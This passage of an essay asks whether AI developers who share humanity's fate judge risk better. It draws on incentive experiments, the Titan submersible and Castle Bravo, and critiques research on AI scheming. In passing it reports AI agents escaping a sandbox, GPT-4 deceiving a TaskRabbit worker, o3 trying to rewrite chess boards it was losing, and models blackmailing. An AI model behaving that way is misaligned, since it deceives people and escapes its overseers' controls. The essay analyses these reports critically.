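- *Failure of contingent thinking* means not working out what would prove a claim false. Four cards show 3, 8, green and brown, and someone claims that every even card is green on the other side. You should turn over the 8 and the brown card, but many people turn over the green one.
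- *Intuitive reasoning* means accepting the first answer that comes to mind. If a bat and a ball cost 110 shillings together and the bat costs 100 more than the ball, the ball costs 5 shillings, although 10 feels right.

Everyone first worked on one kind of problem for a flat payment. For a second kind, the researchers randomly offered each person either a standard bonus of 130 shillings, about $1.30, or a bonus of 13,000 shillings. The larger bonus was slightly more than the typical student's monthly income and would buy about as much in Kenya as $2,350 in the United States.

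The students offered the large bonus tried harder, but their answers were hardly any better. They spent 39% more time on each question than students offered the standard bonus, with increases ranging from 24% to 52% across the tasks.

| Task | Correct with standard bonus | Correct with a bonus 100 times larger |
|---|---|---|
| Bat-and-ball questions | 38% | 48% |
| Base rates, in percentages | 11% | 8% |
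| Base rates, in counts with a diagram | 25% | 33% |
| Cards with numbers and colors | 19% | 14% |
| The same card problem, about underage drinking | 59% | 62% |

Only the improvement on the bat-and-ball questions was statistically significant. Large bonuses did not reduce anchoring. Raising the arbitrary number from 20 to 80 increased the average estimate by about 29 points with the standard bonus and about 30 with the large one.

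The students didn't realize how often they were wrong. Their confidence averaged 6.2 on a scale from 0 to 7 for both the card problems and the bat-and-ball questions, although most of their answers to both were wrong. Confidence hardly changed with the size of the bonus. Enke and colleagues also asked 68 researchers and students familiar with experimental economics to predict the results. These experts overestimated the effect of the bonus, expecting performance to improve by about 25% between the standard bonus and the large one.

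Earlier experiments mostly used much smaller rewards, but their results were similar. In 1999, Colin Camerer and Robin Hogarth reviewed 74 experiments on financial incentives and found that paying people more usually made no difference to their average performance. Enke and colleagues quote their conclusion that "no replicated study has made rationality violations disappear purely by raising incentives." Camerer and Hogarth compared thinking to production, which needs both labor and capital. Incentives can quickly increase effort (the labor), but not the knowledge and skills that a problem requires (the capital). Paying people did help when they lacked only effort.

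Very large rewards can make people perform worse. Dan Ariely and colleagues (2009) offered people in rural India bonuses for games of memory, creativity and motor skill, with a top prize worth about half a year's ordinary spending. Those offered the largest bonuses generally did worst. In a second experiment, with American students, larger bonuses made them faster at pressing two keys in turn but worse at adding numbers. Most of these tasks tested skill under pressure rather than biases in judgment, so the results may not apply to a researcher who can take months over a decision.

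None of these experiments put anyone's life at stake, which is a serious limitation here. A month's income is much less than a life. The students in Nairobi had only a few minutes alone with an unfamiliar puzzle, whereas an AI researcher has years, expert colleagues and the chance to invent better tests. Stakes also matter more for some tasks than others. Enke and colleagues note that larger rewards often bring people's play in strategic games closer to what game theory predicts. So the experiments don't show that fear of death can't improve anyone's judgment. But anyone who says it does needs to explain how, and greater effort alone is a weak explanation.

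### When extra effort helps

In the Nairobi data, the chance of solving a problem was only about one percentage point higher for each additional minute spent on it. Enke and colleagues suggest that students mostly needed "the right way of looking at the problem", which is hard to find just by spending more time. The bat-and-ball questions were an exception because the mistake is easy to catch. Anyone who adds up the prices will see that a ball costing 10 shillings and a bat costing 110 come to 120.

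The same is true of safety tests. Suppose an AI system has a dangerous fault and each test has, say, an independent 30% chance of finding it. One test will miss the fault 70% of the time, five will all miss it about 17% of the time, and ten will all miss it about 3% of the time. A researcher frightened enough to run ten tests instead of one is far less likely to pass a dangerous system.

But suppose half of all dangerous faults are of a kind these tests can't detect. One test will then miss the fault 85% of the time, ten will miss it 51% of the time, and a thousand will still miss it half the time. To do better, the researcher needs a different kind of test, and may not know it is missing.

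People usually learn that their methods are inadequate by finding out that they got something wrong. The psychologists Daniel Kahneman and Gary Klein had long disagreed about how far to trust expert intuition, but in 2009 they agreed on two conditions for trusting it. The expert's field must have regular patterns to learn, and the expert must have had enough practice with good feedback to learn them. Weather forecasters tend to do well because they find out the next day whether it rained. When they forecast a 30% chance of rain, it rains on roughly 30% of those days. This match between stated confidence and results is called *calibration*.

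On the If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies website, Yudkowsky and Soares make a similar point about bridge builders. A contractor with years of records might reliably tell you that one project in five runs into trouble. One who has never built a bridge might also say 20%, but with no experience to base it on and while dismissing engineers' letters about specific problems with the site. Both contractors may be equally honest, and both may want to finish the bridge on time.

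### The Titan submersible

On 18 June 2023, the submersible Titan imploded on its way down to the wreck of the Titanic, killing all five people aboard. The pilot, Stockton Rush, ran OceanGate, the company that had designed and built it. He had made the final decisions about whether it was safe, and his own life depended on them as directly as his passengers' lives did.

Deep-diving submersibles normally have steel or titanium hulls, usually spheres, which spread the pressure evenly. Titan's hull was a carbon fiber cylinder glued to titanium ends. Carbon fiber can be very strong, but repeated dives may damage it, and OceanGate didn't know how many dives this hull would survive. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Marine transportation safety investigation report M23A0169* explains that normal practice would be to put full-scale models through hundreds or possibly thousands of pressure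 cycles. OceanGate put the final hull through four cycles in a test facility. Two smaller models had failed at pressures equivalent to 3,000 and 3,300 meters, less than the Titanic's depth of about 3,800 meters. The company and its contractor blamed waviness in the carbon fiber, which they thought the models' small size had made worse. OceanGate then changed its manufacturing method and built no small models to test the new method.

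Rush had plenty of warning. Boeing had studied the design and cautioned that damage to the inner surface could make the whole cylinder buckle. In January 2018, OceanGate's director of marine operations raised safety concerns after inspecting the first version of the hull. The U.S. Coast Guard's *Report of the Marine Board of Investigation* (2025) quotes Rush's reply that the director's idea of the correct way was "fundamentally opposite of the approach that I want to take". OceanGate fired the director shortly afterwards, and he filed a whistleblower complaint. Also in 2018, specialists in crewed submersibles drafted a letter through the Marine Technology Society, warning that OceanGate's experimental approach could end in catastrophe.

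Rush acted on some signs of danger. When OceanGate found damage in the first hull in 2019, it retired that hull and built another. He also relied on a system that he thought would warn him if the new hull began to fail. It used eight acoustic sensors to detect breaking fibers and strain gauges to measure how much the hull deformed under pressure. Some earlier hulls had made loud noises before they failed, so Rush and his engineers assumed this one would give them time to escape.

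They hadn't tested that assumption properly. A Boeing engineer told investigators that a hull could buckle without triggering an acoustic warning. The system also discarded its acoustic history after each dive, so it couldn't show damage building up. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, a crew at the Titanic's depth would have needed at least three and a half hours to reach the surface and get out, and nobody knew whether a warning would come that early.

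On 15 July 2022, near the end of the submersible's 80th dive, people aboard and in a boat at the surface heard a loud bang. Five of the acoustic sensors recorded a huge spike, and the other three had probably stopped working. The strain readings jumped at the same moment. The director of engineering noticed the change and reported it to Rush, who hadn't been piloting that day. Rush concluded that the submersible had shifted in its frame and said no further investigation was necessary.

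He could have learned more from the data. In an undamaged hull, strain should rise steadily with depth. The U.S. Coast Guard found that it did so until the bang, but not in shallow water on the next three dives. OceanGate had plotted strain against time, which hid the change. The change was obvious when investigators plotted the same readings against depth.

According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, layers of carbon fiber had probably separated, so they behaved differently near the surface. As the submersible went deeper, the water would have pressed them back together, returning the readings to normal. A person checking the hull only at great depth, where the danger was greatest, would have seen nothing unusual.

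Investigators disagree slightly about the cause of the damage. The U.S. Coast Guard thinks the bang was probably the layers separating. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada says it can't determine whether the bang led to the strange readings, because OceanGate never inspected the hull thoroughly. The NTSB (2025), the American agency that investigates transport accidents, lists OceanGate's flawed analysis of the sensor data among the safety issues. gCaptain reports that the NTSB found further damage after dive 82, and that OceanGate didn't know the submersible was damaged.

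Past success probably made it harder to see the danger. According to the BBC, the submersible had completed 13 successful dives to the Titanic in the two years before the disaster. Even if each dive had carried a 5% chance of killing everyone, the submersible would have had a 51% chance of completing all 13. Damage to the hull was also building up, so surviving one dive didn't show that the next would be equally safe.

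Some of this went beyond honest error. The U.S. Coast Guard says that OceanGate added the first hull's 49 dives to the second hull's total, which made the second seem better tested than it was. Employees who raised concerns risked losing their jobs. In 2022, a director told a contractor who had raised several, including passengers' worries about the bang, "You have a bad attitude, you don't have an explorer mindset". The company then sent her home early. The Republic's *Titan sub disaster tied to ignored warnings and weak oversight* reports that investigators concluded Rush "exhibited negligence" that contributed to the deaths of the other four people.

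Rush could therefore mislead others about the evidence while believing in the submersible enough to get into it himself. His presence on board was good evidence that he didn't expect to die that day. But a passenger who took it as evidence of a sound hull was relying on the judgment of a man who, according to the U.S. Coast Guard, lacked the carbon fiber expertise to interpret his own data. Motivated reasoning may also have biased him, but even an unbiased reading of the data would have required that expertise.

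Titan is only one case, and a notorious one. Investigators don't write long reports about cautious engineers who come home safely, so we can't use disasters to estimate how often people misjudge risks to themselves. But disasters do show that someone can have an enormous stake in being right, receive years of warnings and still be wrong.

### Other experts who ran the risks they judged

Yudkowsky and Soares give several older examples. Max Valier, an Austrian rocket pioneer, died in 1930 when an experimental engine exploded. He presumably knew that rockets were dangerous, so his death may show a willingness to take risks more than poor judgment. His apprentice later developed better safety precautions, which was possible because the explosion hadn't killed everyone who worked on rockets.

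Thomas Midgley Jr. is a better example of misplaced confidence. He developed leaded gasoline and insisted it was safe, though working with lead had already made him ill. In 1924, after several workers at plants making the additive had died, he washed his hands in the additive in front of reporters and inhaled its vapor. This was a real-life version of the king taking his own vaccine. It showed Midgley's confidence, but the reporters could learn almost nothing about the effects of years of exposure from watching him survive a minute of it.

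Experts whose own lives are at stake sometimes get the answer right. In 1942, physicists planning the atomic bomb considered whether its heat might start a runaway fusion reaction in the air's nitrogen, which could burn up the atmosphere and kill everyone, including them. Hans Bethe's calculations persuaded his colleagues that this was extremely unlikely, and they tested the first bomb in July 1945. Emil Konopinski, Cloyd Marvin and Edward Teller set out the full argument the following year in Los Alamos report LA-602.

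They compared the energy that fusion would add to the hot air with the energy that the air would lose as radiation. Even with assumptions that favored ignition, the losses were greater, so any reaction would die out. They were right, though they cautioned that the argument was complicated and lacked a satisfactory experimental basis, and they recommended more work.

American weapons scientists did much worse in 1954. On 1 March, they tested a hydrogen bomb, Castle Bravo, at Bikini Atoll in the Pacific. They had predicted a yield of about 6 megatons, but it was 15. The designers knew that the lithium-6 in the fuel would produce tritium, which feeds fusion, but assumed that the lithium-7 would contribute very little. Fast neutrons split the lithium-7 too and made much more tritium than expected. Fallout reached inhabited islands and a Japanese fishing boat, and one of the boat's crew later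 died. It also trapped the firing team in its bunker.

Someone who believes in shared fate could point out that the physicists were right when all humanity was at risk and wrong when the danger was more limited. The thought of burning up the atmosphere may well have made them more careful, and their generous assumptions are what you'd hope to see from frightened experts. But the atmosphere question was also easier. They only needed to show that fusion would release less energy than the air would lose. The Bravo team needed an accurate figure, and neglecting one reaction made their prediction wrong by a factor of 2.5.

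Two calculations can't settle how much the stakes mattered, but they suggest that it is more useful to look for a well-understood upper limit on the danger, with a margin wide enough to absorb mistakes, than to look for fear. AI researchers have no generally accepted limit of this kind for a superintelligence.

### Why the most optimistic builders go first

*Overconfidence* means being more certain than your record justifies. The students in Nairobi were overconfident about puzzles, and Rush about his hull. But even if experts as a group are perfectly calibrated, dangerous projects can still be run by people who underestimate the danger, because those who see the least danger are the most willing to go ahead.

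Imagine that 20 teams could each build a superintelligence and that the true chance of it killing everyone is 50%. All the teams want to live. Each estimates the risk independently. The estimates are right on average but have a standard deviation of 15 percentage points, so about two thirds of them fall between 35% and 65%. On average, the most optimistic team will put the risk at about 22%.

Suppose each team goes ahead if it estimates the risk at below 25%. That threshold is 25 percentage points, or 1.67 standard deviations, below the true risk, so each team has a 4.8% chance of going ahead. The chance that none of the 20 teams does so is 0.952^20, or about 38%. This leaves a 62% chance that at least one team goes ahead, and that chance rises with the number of teams.

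| Number of teams | Average estimate of the most optimistic team | Chance that at least one goes ahead |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 50% | 5% |
| 5 | 33% | 22% |
| 20 | 22% | 62% |
| 100 | 12% | 99% |

No team in this example is reckless or dishonest, and all of them would refuse to go ahead if they knew the true risk. The team that does go ahead also fears for its life, so asking whether it does wouldn't help. An outsider who hears its estimate is hearing from the team most likely to have made a large mistake.

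Nick Bostrom, Thomas Douglas and Anders Sandberg called this problem the *unilateralist's curse* in a 2016 paper. It arises when several people can each act, without the others' agreement, in a way that affects everyone. Bostrom and his colleagues show that if each person relies on their own judgment, the group will take a harmful action too often even when everyone cares only about the common good, so better motives can't solve the problem.

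Better judgment helps. If the standard deviation of the errors were 10 points instead of 15, the chance that at least one of the 20 teams went ahead would fall from 62% to 12%. Sharing estimates would help even more, because the average of 20 independent estimates would have a standard deviation of only about 3.4 points and would practically never fall below 25%. A team that learned it was the most optimistic of the 20 would also have good reason to doubt its estimate.

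Real teams' errors aren't completely independent, because the teams read the same papers, hire from one another and use similar tests. This makes it less likely that one team will be far more optimistic than the rest, but it also makes averaging less useful. In the extreme case, where all 20 teams make the same error, the chance that any goes ahead is back to 4.8%, but if one does, they all do. If they have all overlooked the same danger, as the Bravo designers overlooked the effect of lithium-7, comparing notes won't reveal it.

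AI researchers' actual estimates vary widely. Yudkowsky and Soares quote Shane Legg, a co-founder of Google DeepMind, as putting the chance of human extinction within a year of roughly human-level AI at "Maybe 5%, maybe 50%." The former head of OpenAI's team for aligning superintelligence put the chance of catastrophe between 10% and 90%. These numbers refer to slightly different events, so we can't use them to measure anyone's error. But when experts give ranges this wide, an error of 15 points seems plausible.

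Yudkowsky and Soares think selection began when people decided whether to start AI companies. They write that in 2015 some people already worried that aligning superintelligence might be difficult in the way rocket launches are, and "None of them founded OpenAI." They add that founders of bold startups often overestimate their chances, because people with lower expectations are less likely to try.

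This can't be the full explanation, since Altman was already warning about the danger before he co-founded OpenAI. But someone can fear a technology and still be unusually optimistic about making it safe. If people with that kind of optimism are more likely to become company leaders, those leaders would speak sincerely about the danger and trust their own solutions too much.

### Pilots and others who share their clients' fate

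Airline pilots are the obvious counterexample. They die if the plane crashes, and fatal accidents on commercial jets now happen on far fewer than one flight in a million. Passengers often find it reassuring that the pilot is on board with them, and that's reasonable.

But early pilots had just as much to lose, and they crashed far more often. In 1935, two of the most experienced test pilots in the United States took off in a new Boeing bomber without releasing a lock on its controls. The plane stalled and crashed, and both men died of their injuries. Army pilots responded by writing a checklist so that nobody would have to remember every step.

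Anesthesia suggests that people can learn to work very safely without risking their own lives. Deaths from anesthesia fell sharply over the second half of the 20th century as doctors improved their monitoring and learned from accidents. The comparison is imperfect because anesthetists care about their patients and have careers to protect, but they made most of this progress through better methods and feedback.

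Other deep-sea pilots had also shared their passengers' fate, and the U.S. Coast Guard says established protocols contributed to commercial submersibles' strong safety record before Titan. Rush had the same personal stake as those pilots but avoided the independent checks that many of them accepted. An explorer who had dived 10,908 meters into the Mariana Trench told investigators that deep dives where a submersible might become entangled should at least have a small remotely operated vehicle on hand to assess the situation. OceanGate had none on the scene when Titan became caught on the Titanic's wreckage during dive 80.

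Shared fate may still deserve some of the credit. People who could die in an accident have a strong reason to report near misses and put up with tedious checklists, so their fear can help establish good procedures. But whatever fear of death Rush had didn't lead him to welcome such procedures.

AI developers do get feedback from failures that kill nobody. When OpenAI's agents escaped their sandbox in July 2026, the company learned that its barriers were weaker than it had thought. If dangerous superintelligence fails in ways that resemble the failures of today's systems, developers who want to live could learn a great deal before building it, as aircraft designers learn from near misses. Alignment pessimists doubt that the lessons will carry over. Yudkowsky and Soares write of having to align a superintelligence "on the first try", because a serious enough failure would leave nobody to make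 a second attempt. If they are right, researchers will have to judge the most important case before they get feedback on any case like it.

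## Checking for motivated reasoning about the safety of one's own work

Suppose a researcher who badly wants to live runs ten safety tests on a new AI system. Eight results look reassuring and two look alarming. The researcher spends a week going over the two alarming tests, finds a real flaw in each, and concludes that the system is safe. A liar would have hidden the alarming results, but this researcher reports them and the flaws openly. Still, nobody checked the eight reassuring tests as closely, and they may have flaws too.

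This is *motivated reasoning*, which differs from ordinary error because it depends on what the person hoped to find. Someone who misplaces a decimal point gets the same wrong answer whichever result they want, but this researcher would have spent the week on the other eight tests if they had wanted to prove the system dangerous.

### How people reach the conclusion they want

Kunda (1990), in *The Case for Motivated Reasoning*, reviewed decades of psychological research and proposed that people who want a particular answer search their memory for facts and rules that support it, and may combine these into new theories. For example, a student who wants to believe in a bright academic future may remember more successes than failures, and then work out why someone with their personality is bound to do well. The student doesn't notice that they are using only part of what they know, or that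 they could have argued the opposite equally well. Psychologists call this an "illusion of objectivity".

Motivated reasoning has a limit, because people try to build a case that would persuade a neutral observer. If they can't find the evidence for it, they give up the conclusion, however much they wanted it. As Kunda puts it, people believe what they want to believe "only to the extent that reason permits".

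How easily people can justify believing what they hope is true depends on the feedback they get. A pilot who hopes the tank is full can't go on believing it once the engine stops, but an AI developer can go on hoping for years that a method will work on superintelligence, because no test on today's systems would settle the question and someone can always offer a respectable argument that it will work.

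Experiments by the economist Jan Engelmann and colleagues, published in 2024, suggest that personal danger can make motivated reasoning worse. Participants had to identify patterns on a screen, knowing that some patterns meant they might get an electric shock. They were less likely to identify those patterns correctly than the others, and the bias was larger when the patterns were harder to make out. An electric shock is far less serious than human extinction, but the participants did have a personal stake in the outcome, and it didn't make them better at recognizing the threat.

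Wanting to be accurate can help. Kunda describes experiments in which people who expected to justify their judgments to others relied less on first impressions and ethnic stereotypes, and were less overconfident. But people who saw the evidence before learning that they would have to justify their judgments were as biased as anyone else. Wanting to be accurate also didn't help when people didn't know a better way to reason, much as large bonuses mostly didn't help in Nairobi.

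In those experiments, nobody had a reason to prefer one answer to another. A researcher who would die in an AI catastrophe has equally strong reasons to find out whether the system is safe and to hope that it is. People who invoke shared fate usually mention only the wish to find out.

Thinking harder doesn't necessarily remove the bias either, since a clever researcher with plenty of time may just find better reasons for the same conclusion. Kahan points out in *What is Motivated Reasoning?* that people's wishes can steer slow, systematic analysis as well as gut reactions, and that some studies have found this bias in how expert scientists judge evidence.

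### A lawsuit in the laboratory

It's hard to show that someone's wishes caused their beliefs. An optimistic AI developer may have become a developer because they were already optimistic. The economists Linda Babcock and George Loewenstein and their colleagues avoided this problem by randomly assigning people opposing interests.

Babcock, Loewenstein and Issacharoff (1997), in *Creating Convergence*, asked 98 business students to negotiate in pairs over a lawsuit in which a motorcyclist was suing a driver for $100,000 after an accident. Both students read the same 27 pages of testimony and other facts, and knew that a judge had read them too. If they couldn't agree on a payment within 30 minutes, the motorcyclist would get whatever the judge had awarded, which turned out to be $30,560. Every five minutes of delay cost each side $5,000 in legal fees. The sums were imaginary, but the results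 counted toward the students' grades.

Before negotiating, each student privately guessed the judge's award and earned money or extra grade points for a close guess. A biased guess therefore made them less likely to earn the reward and didn't help them in the negotiation. Plaintiffs still guessed about $22,000 more than defendants, on average.

Half the pairs had an extra task. After reading the case, each student had to list the weaknesses of their own side.

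| Average result for each pair | No extra task | Listing own weaknesses |
|---|---|---|
| Plaintiff's guess minus defendant's guess | $21,783 | $4,676 |
| Pairs that failed to settle | 35% | 4% |
| Legal costs | $27,308 | $13,478 |

The students had no history with the case, so their earlier opinions can't explain the gap between plaintiffs and defendants. In a related 1995 experiment, 28% of pairs failed to settle when they learned their sides before reading the case, compared with 6% when they learned them afterwards. People can't read a case selectively in favor of their side if they don't yet know which side is theirs. Babcock and Loewenstein (1997), in *Explaining Bargaining Impasse*, conclude that the bias comes from evaluating information selectively, which fits Kunda's account.

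Warning people about the bias did not help. According to Babcock and colleagues, people who heard about it expected their opponents to be biased but seemed to think they themselves were immune.

Hippel and Hoeppner (2019), in *Biased judgements of fairness in bargaining*, repeated the 1995 experiment in a computer laboratory. People who knew their side in advance were again less likely to settle, but the effect was much smaller, and one of the statistical analyses favored no effect. Hippel and Hoeppner still count the replication as a success, partly because people who weighed the legal arguments in their own favor settled less often, as the theory predicts. The bias seems to be real, but it is probably smaller than the original figures suggest.

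The remedy may also be weaker outside the laboratory. In *Towards a Better Understanding of Lawyers' Judgmental Biases in Client Representation*, Stark and Milyavsky (2019) tested 468 law students. Listing weaknesses made the students' predictions of the verdict less biased, but they still favored their own side when judging what would be fair. A similar remedy failed in an earlier study of practicing lawyers with real cases. Those researchers suggested that lawyers who are more invested in a case may resist it more. Stark and Milyavsky also describe an experiment in which a 100-euro reward for accurate predictions didn't reduce the bias.

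The lawsuits differ from AI development because a plaintiff and a defendant want opposite things, while everyone wants AI not to kill them. The experiment in Thompson and Loewenstein's *Egocentric Interpretations of Fairness and Interpersonal Conflict* (1992) is a little closer to AI development, because negotiators who failed to agree faced a strike that hurt both sides. The negotiators still had self-serving ideas of a fair outcome. But their interests conflicted over how to divide the gains, whereas shared fate is supposed to help because nobody gains from extinction.

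### How denial can spread through a group with a common fate

Roland Bénabou, an economist at Princeton, showed in his 2013 paper *Groupthink* that people with a common interest can still encourage one another's denial, even when nobody pressures anyone or tries to please a leader. In his model, each person privately chooses how to treat bad news that all of them have received.

In the model, a group is working on a joint project when a warning arrives. Each member can accept the warning and stop, or deny it and carry on. Members feel cheerful now if they expect the project to succeed and miserable if they expect disaster. Each member's eventual result depends partly on what the others do.

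In a simplified version of the model, let k be the share of your colleagues who deny the warning and carry on. If the warning is correct, they will harm you by H × k, where H is the harm you would suffer if all of them carried on. If you accept the warning, you spend the time until then dreading that harm. If you deny it, you look forward to a success worth G instead. Denial therefore makes the present more comfortable by

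s × (G + H × k)

where s is how strongly you feel the future in advance. Carrying on will also cost you D in the end, through your own wasted effort and the extra harm you do to yourself. Denial is the more attractive choice when s × (G + H × k) is greater than D.

Your colleagues will do you the same harm whatever you believe, so denial only spares you from dreading it. When H is positive, their denial harms you, so the more of them are in denial, the more you have to dread and the more attractive denial becomes to you as well. Bénabou calls this "mutually assured delusion". If their persistence helps you instead, H is negative, and each new person in denial gives you less reason to join them.

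The table uses invented numbers, with G = 20, s = 0.5 and D = 25. In the middle column, you can't escape what your colleagues do, and H is 60. In the right-hand column, you can leave early enough to avoid two thirds of the harm, so H is 20.

| Colleagues in denial | Comfort from denial, no escape | Comfort from denial, partial escape |
|---|---|---|
| None | 10 | 10 |
| A quarter | 17.5 | 12.5 |
| Half | 25 | 15 |
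| Three quarters | 32.5 | 17.5 |
| All | 40 | 20 |

Denying the warning loses a person 25 points, so someone who can leave always does better by accepting it. Someone who can't leave will accept it if fewer than half of the others deny it, and deny it if more than half do. The same group can therefore end up all accepting the warning or all denying it, depending on how many deny it at the start. If they all deny a correct warning, each loses 60 points because of their colleagues' denial and 25 because of their own. They would have lost nothing if they had all accepted it.

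So a shared fate that nobody can escape can make people's judgment worse. In the earlier example, removing every bad motive lowered the chance of passing an unsafe system from 34% to 30%. If shared fate also led to enough denial to raise that 30% to 35%, an unsafe system would be slightly more likely to pass than it was with the bad motives.

Whether this happens in AI companies depends on several assumptions. The harm must come mostly from other people's actions, and facing the facts must not enable any one person to prevent it. That fits an engineer who thinks a rival will build superintelligence anyway. It fits the head of a leading company less well, because a leader who accepted the warning might be able to stop the project, and one who denied it would lose that chance. People must also respond to dread by looking away, whereas some frightened people check repeatedly for danger. In the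 full model, people may also suspect that they have been ignoring bad news, which makes denial less comforting.

Nobody has tested the whole model on AI developers. The experiment with electric shocks supports the assumption that people see less of what they dread. Bénabou illustrates the rest of the model with cases such as the space shuttle accidents and the collapse of Enron, which he chose knowing how they ended. Little direct evidence shows whether denial becomes contagious for the reason he gives. Still, his model shows that shared fate could make denial contagious, so it can't be assumed to improve judgment.

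### Yudkowsky and Soares's diagnosis of the AI companies

Yudkowsky and Soares blame hopeful ideas and familiarity with danger more than contagious denial. On the website for *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they describe company heads who can't give even a mildly detailed plan for the known technical problems and rely on an exciting idea that is supposed to make them easy. They compare them to Linus Pauling, who won two Nobel Prizes and then promoted huge doses of vitamin C as a cure for diseases including cancer and heart disease, despite the evidence against it. They also mention the *planning fallacy*, people's tendency to underestimate how long a project will take and how much will go wrong.

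Yudkowsky and Soares use anesthesia as an example of people growing used to danger. By the 1950s, between 1 and 10 patients in every 10,000 died from it, and the rate hardly changed for more than two decades. Later anesthetists cut it to about a hundredth of that. Yudkowsky and Soares quote two scholars who argue that a lack of information wasn't the problem, since researchers had studied anesthesia safety extensively throughout. Anesthetists compared their death rate with the higher ones elsewhere in medicine, thought it was good, and treated each death as unavoidable bad luck. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI researchers who exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe have similarly stopped noticing how large the numbers are.

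The case of Ronald Fisher, a founder of modern statistics, is closer to shared fate. In the 1950s, he argued that the link between smoking and lung cancer didn't prove that smoking was the cause, since some gene might make people both enjoy tobacco and develop cancer. Fisher smoked, so he had a personal interest in getting the answer right. He died of colon cancer, which, according to the website, long-term smokers get 39% more often than nonsmokers. That makes the chance that smoking caused his cancer about 28%.

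Fisher may have doubted that smoking causes cancer because he smoked, because the tobacco industry paid him as a consultant, or because he had spent his career teaching scientists not to confuse correlation with causation. His objection was reasonable when the first studies appeared and became much less so as evidence accumulated. Yudkowsky and Soares answer "Maybe" when they ask whether he knew, on some level, that his argument was bad. If people still can't agree on what motivated Fisher, whose published work anyone can read, they will find it harder to be sure about a living executive they know mainly from interviews.

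The main weakness of the diagnosis is that it's hard to show that AI developers' motives caused their beliefs. Yudkowsky and Soares frequently say they are guessing, and no one can randomly assign people to run AI companies, as Babcock and her colleagues assigned students to be plaintiffs. Psychologists had a similar problem in the 1970s, when, as Kunda recounts, critics showed that people's earlier beliefs alone could explain every supposed demonstration of motivated reasoning at the time. An AI developer may likewise have heard the arguments for doom and honestly found them weak. Yudkowsky and Soares say they know that nearly all the founders had seen those arguments, having spoken to many of them beforehand, but the founders may have had good reasons for rejecting them.

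Pauling and Fisher show that brilliant people can cling to a mistake. Because this is as true of pessimists as of optimists, their examples don't help to decide which side is mistaken.

### The same test for the pessimists

Alignment pessimists presumably want to live too, so they should hope they are wrong. If people believed only what comforted them, there would be few such pessimists. But other wishes can also influence belief. Someone who has warned of catastrophe for twenty years may want to be proved right, to keep the respect of friends who agree, or to persuade a public that isn't listening.

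In *Lessons from a Chimp*, Summerfield, Luettgau and colleagues (2025) see these pressures in research on scheming. They work at the UK AI Security Institute, a government body that studies the risks of advanced AI, and they take those risks seriously. They say most AI safety researchers are sincerely worried, and that the same small, close-knit group wrote most of the papers claiming that AI systems scheme. In their view, this creates a constant risk of bias and groupthink.

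They compare the field to attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes human language. A chimpanzee called Washoe learned 132 signs and, on seeing a swan for the first time, signed "water bird". This delighted her trainers, who had raised her like a child and would have become famous for a positive result. They wrote down the most impressive moments without working out how often such combinations would occur by chance.

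The psychologist Herbert Terrace also had high hopes for his own chimpanzee, Nim, whom he imagined taking to the African jungle as an interpreter. He recorded every session and counted what Nim signed. After watching many hours of the videos, he found that the trainers had been prompting Nim without realizing it. Terrace probably wanted the experiment to succeed as much as anyone, but with a full record he couldn't justify the conclusion he wanted.

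Summerfield and colleagues find similar problems in well-known claims about AI. OpenAI reported that GPT-4 had pretended to be blind to trick a worker on the website TaskRabbit into solving a test meant to keep out bots. People who repeat the story often leave out that a researcher suggested TaskRabbit and did the web browsing for the model. In another paper, researchers reported that AI models "hack" chess games they are losing. OpenAI's o3 model did try to rewrite the board in 74% of games. But the researchers also counted unexpected moves as hacks because the model might be trying to confuse its opponent, though it might also have been playing badly.

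These are good criticisms of the research, but they don't show that wishful or fearful thinking caused the mistakes. Most of the papers came out quickly and without peer review, which alone could explain many of the mistakes. Summerfield and colleagues don't deny that AI might scheme, now or in the future. Many of their complaints concern invented scenarios that nudge a model toward bad behavior. Those complaints don't apply to the real break-ins at Hugging Face and Modal Labs a year later, although a break-in isn't necessarily scheming.

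Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu (2025) argue in *Unfalsifiable stories of doom* that Yudkowsky and Soares's theory makes predictions only about future superintelligence and can explain anything that today's AI systems do, because it attributes bad behavior to alien motives and good behavior to having merely learned to seem friendly. They compare this to suspecting a coworker who brings in homemade cookies of plotting to poison the office. They add that Yudkowsky and Soares didn't predict that today's language models would be so easy to make friendly, and afterwards said that this had always been compatible with their theory. Barnett, Erdil and Besiroglu have their own reasons to want the pessimists to be wrong, since they founded Mechanize, a company that aims to automate work.

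One of several replies from readers was that an argument about what very capable systems would do can be sound even though no such system exists. A commenter who writes as S.K. added that no present model could survive alone or take over the world, so even a hostile one would have little reason to try. This reasonably explains why good behavior now may be weak evidence about more capable systems, but it doesn't provide a test that the theory could fail.

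Probability can settle part of this dispute. Suppose you think an AI is equally likely to have alien or friendly motives. Suppose also that an AI with alien motives would do something alarming in tests 5% of the time, because its training usually hides them, and a friendly AI would do so 1% of the time. If the AI does something alarming, the chance that its motives are alien rises from 50% to 83%. If it behaves well, the chance falls to 49%. So a pessimist can reasonably treat bad behavior as strong evidence of alien motives and good behavior as very weak evidence against them. But good behavior has to count *slightly* against the pessimist's theory, and a great deal of independent good behavior could count heavily against it. Yudkowsky himself defended this rule in his 2007 essay *Conservation of Expected Evidence*.

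The conclusion also depends on the 1%. Barnett and colleagues reply that humans also blackmail, flatter and go on antisemitic rants, so an AI that learned human motives in training would do these things too. If it would do so 5% of the time rather than 1%, bad behavior is no evidence of which kind of motives the AI has. This is a good objection to the evidence for alien motives, but it isn't very comforting because, as S.K. remarks, making AI safe could then be as hard as preventing the Germans from embracing Nazism.

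Barnett and colleagues have found a weakness in how pessimists use evidence, much as Yudkowsky and Soares found one in how the companies talk about risk. In both disputes, the critics have a stake too, and they can't directly observe what the other side is thinking.

### Signs that an outsider can check

An outsider can still look at how people treat evidence, since this often leaves a record.

One warning sign is that people change a safety limit after a result has broken it. NASA's contractor Morton Thiokol designed the rubber seals in the space shuttle's booster rockets to hold back hot gas without eroding, but on several flights the gas eroded them. In one case, the erosion reached a third of the depth at which a seal had failed in a test, and NASA officials called this a "safety factor of three". In January 1986, a leaking seal destroyed the shuttle Challenger and killed its crew of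 seven. Richard Feynman, a physicist who helped to investigate the accident, objected that the seals were not designed to erode at all, so any erosion meant that something was wrong. He also found that managers put the chance of losing a shuttle at about 1 in 100,000, while engineers tended to say 1 in 100.

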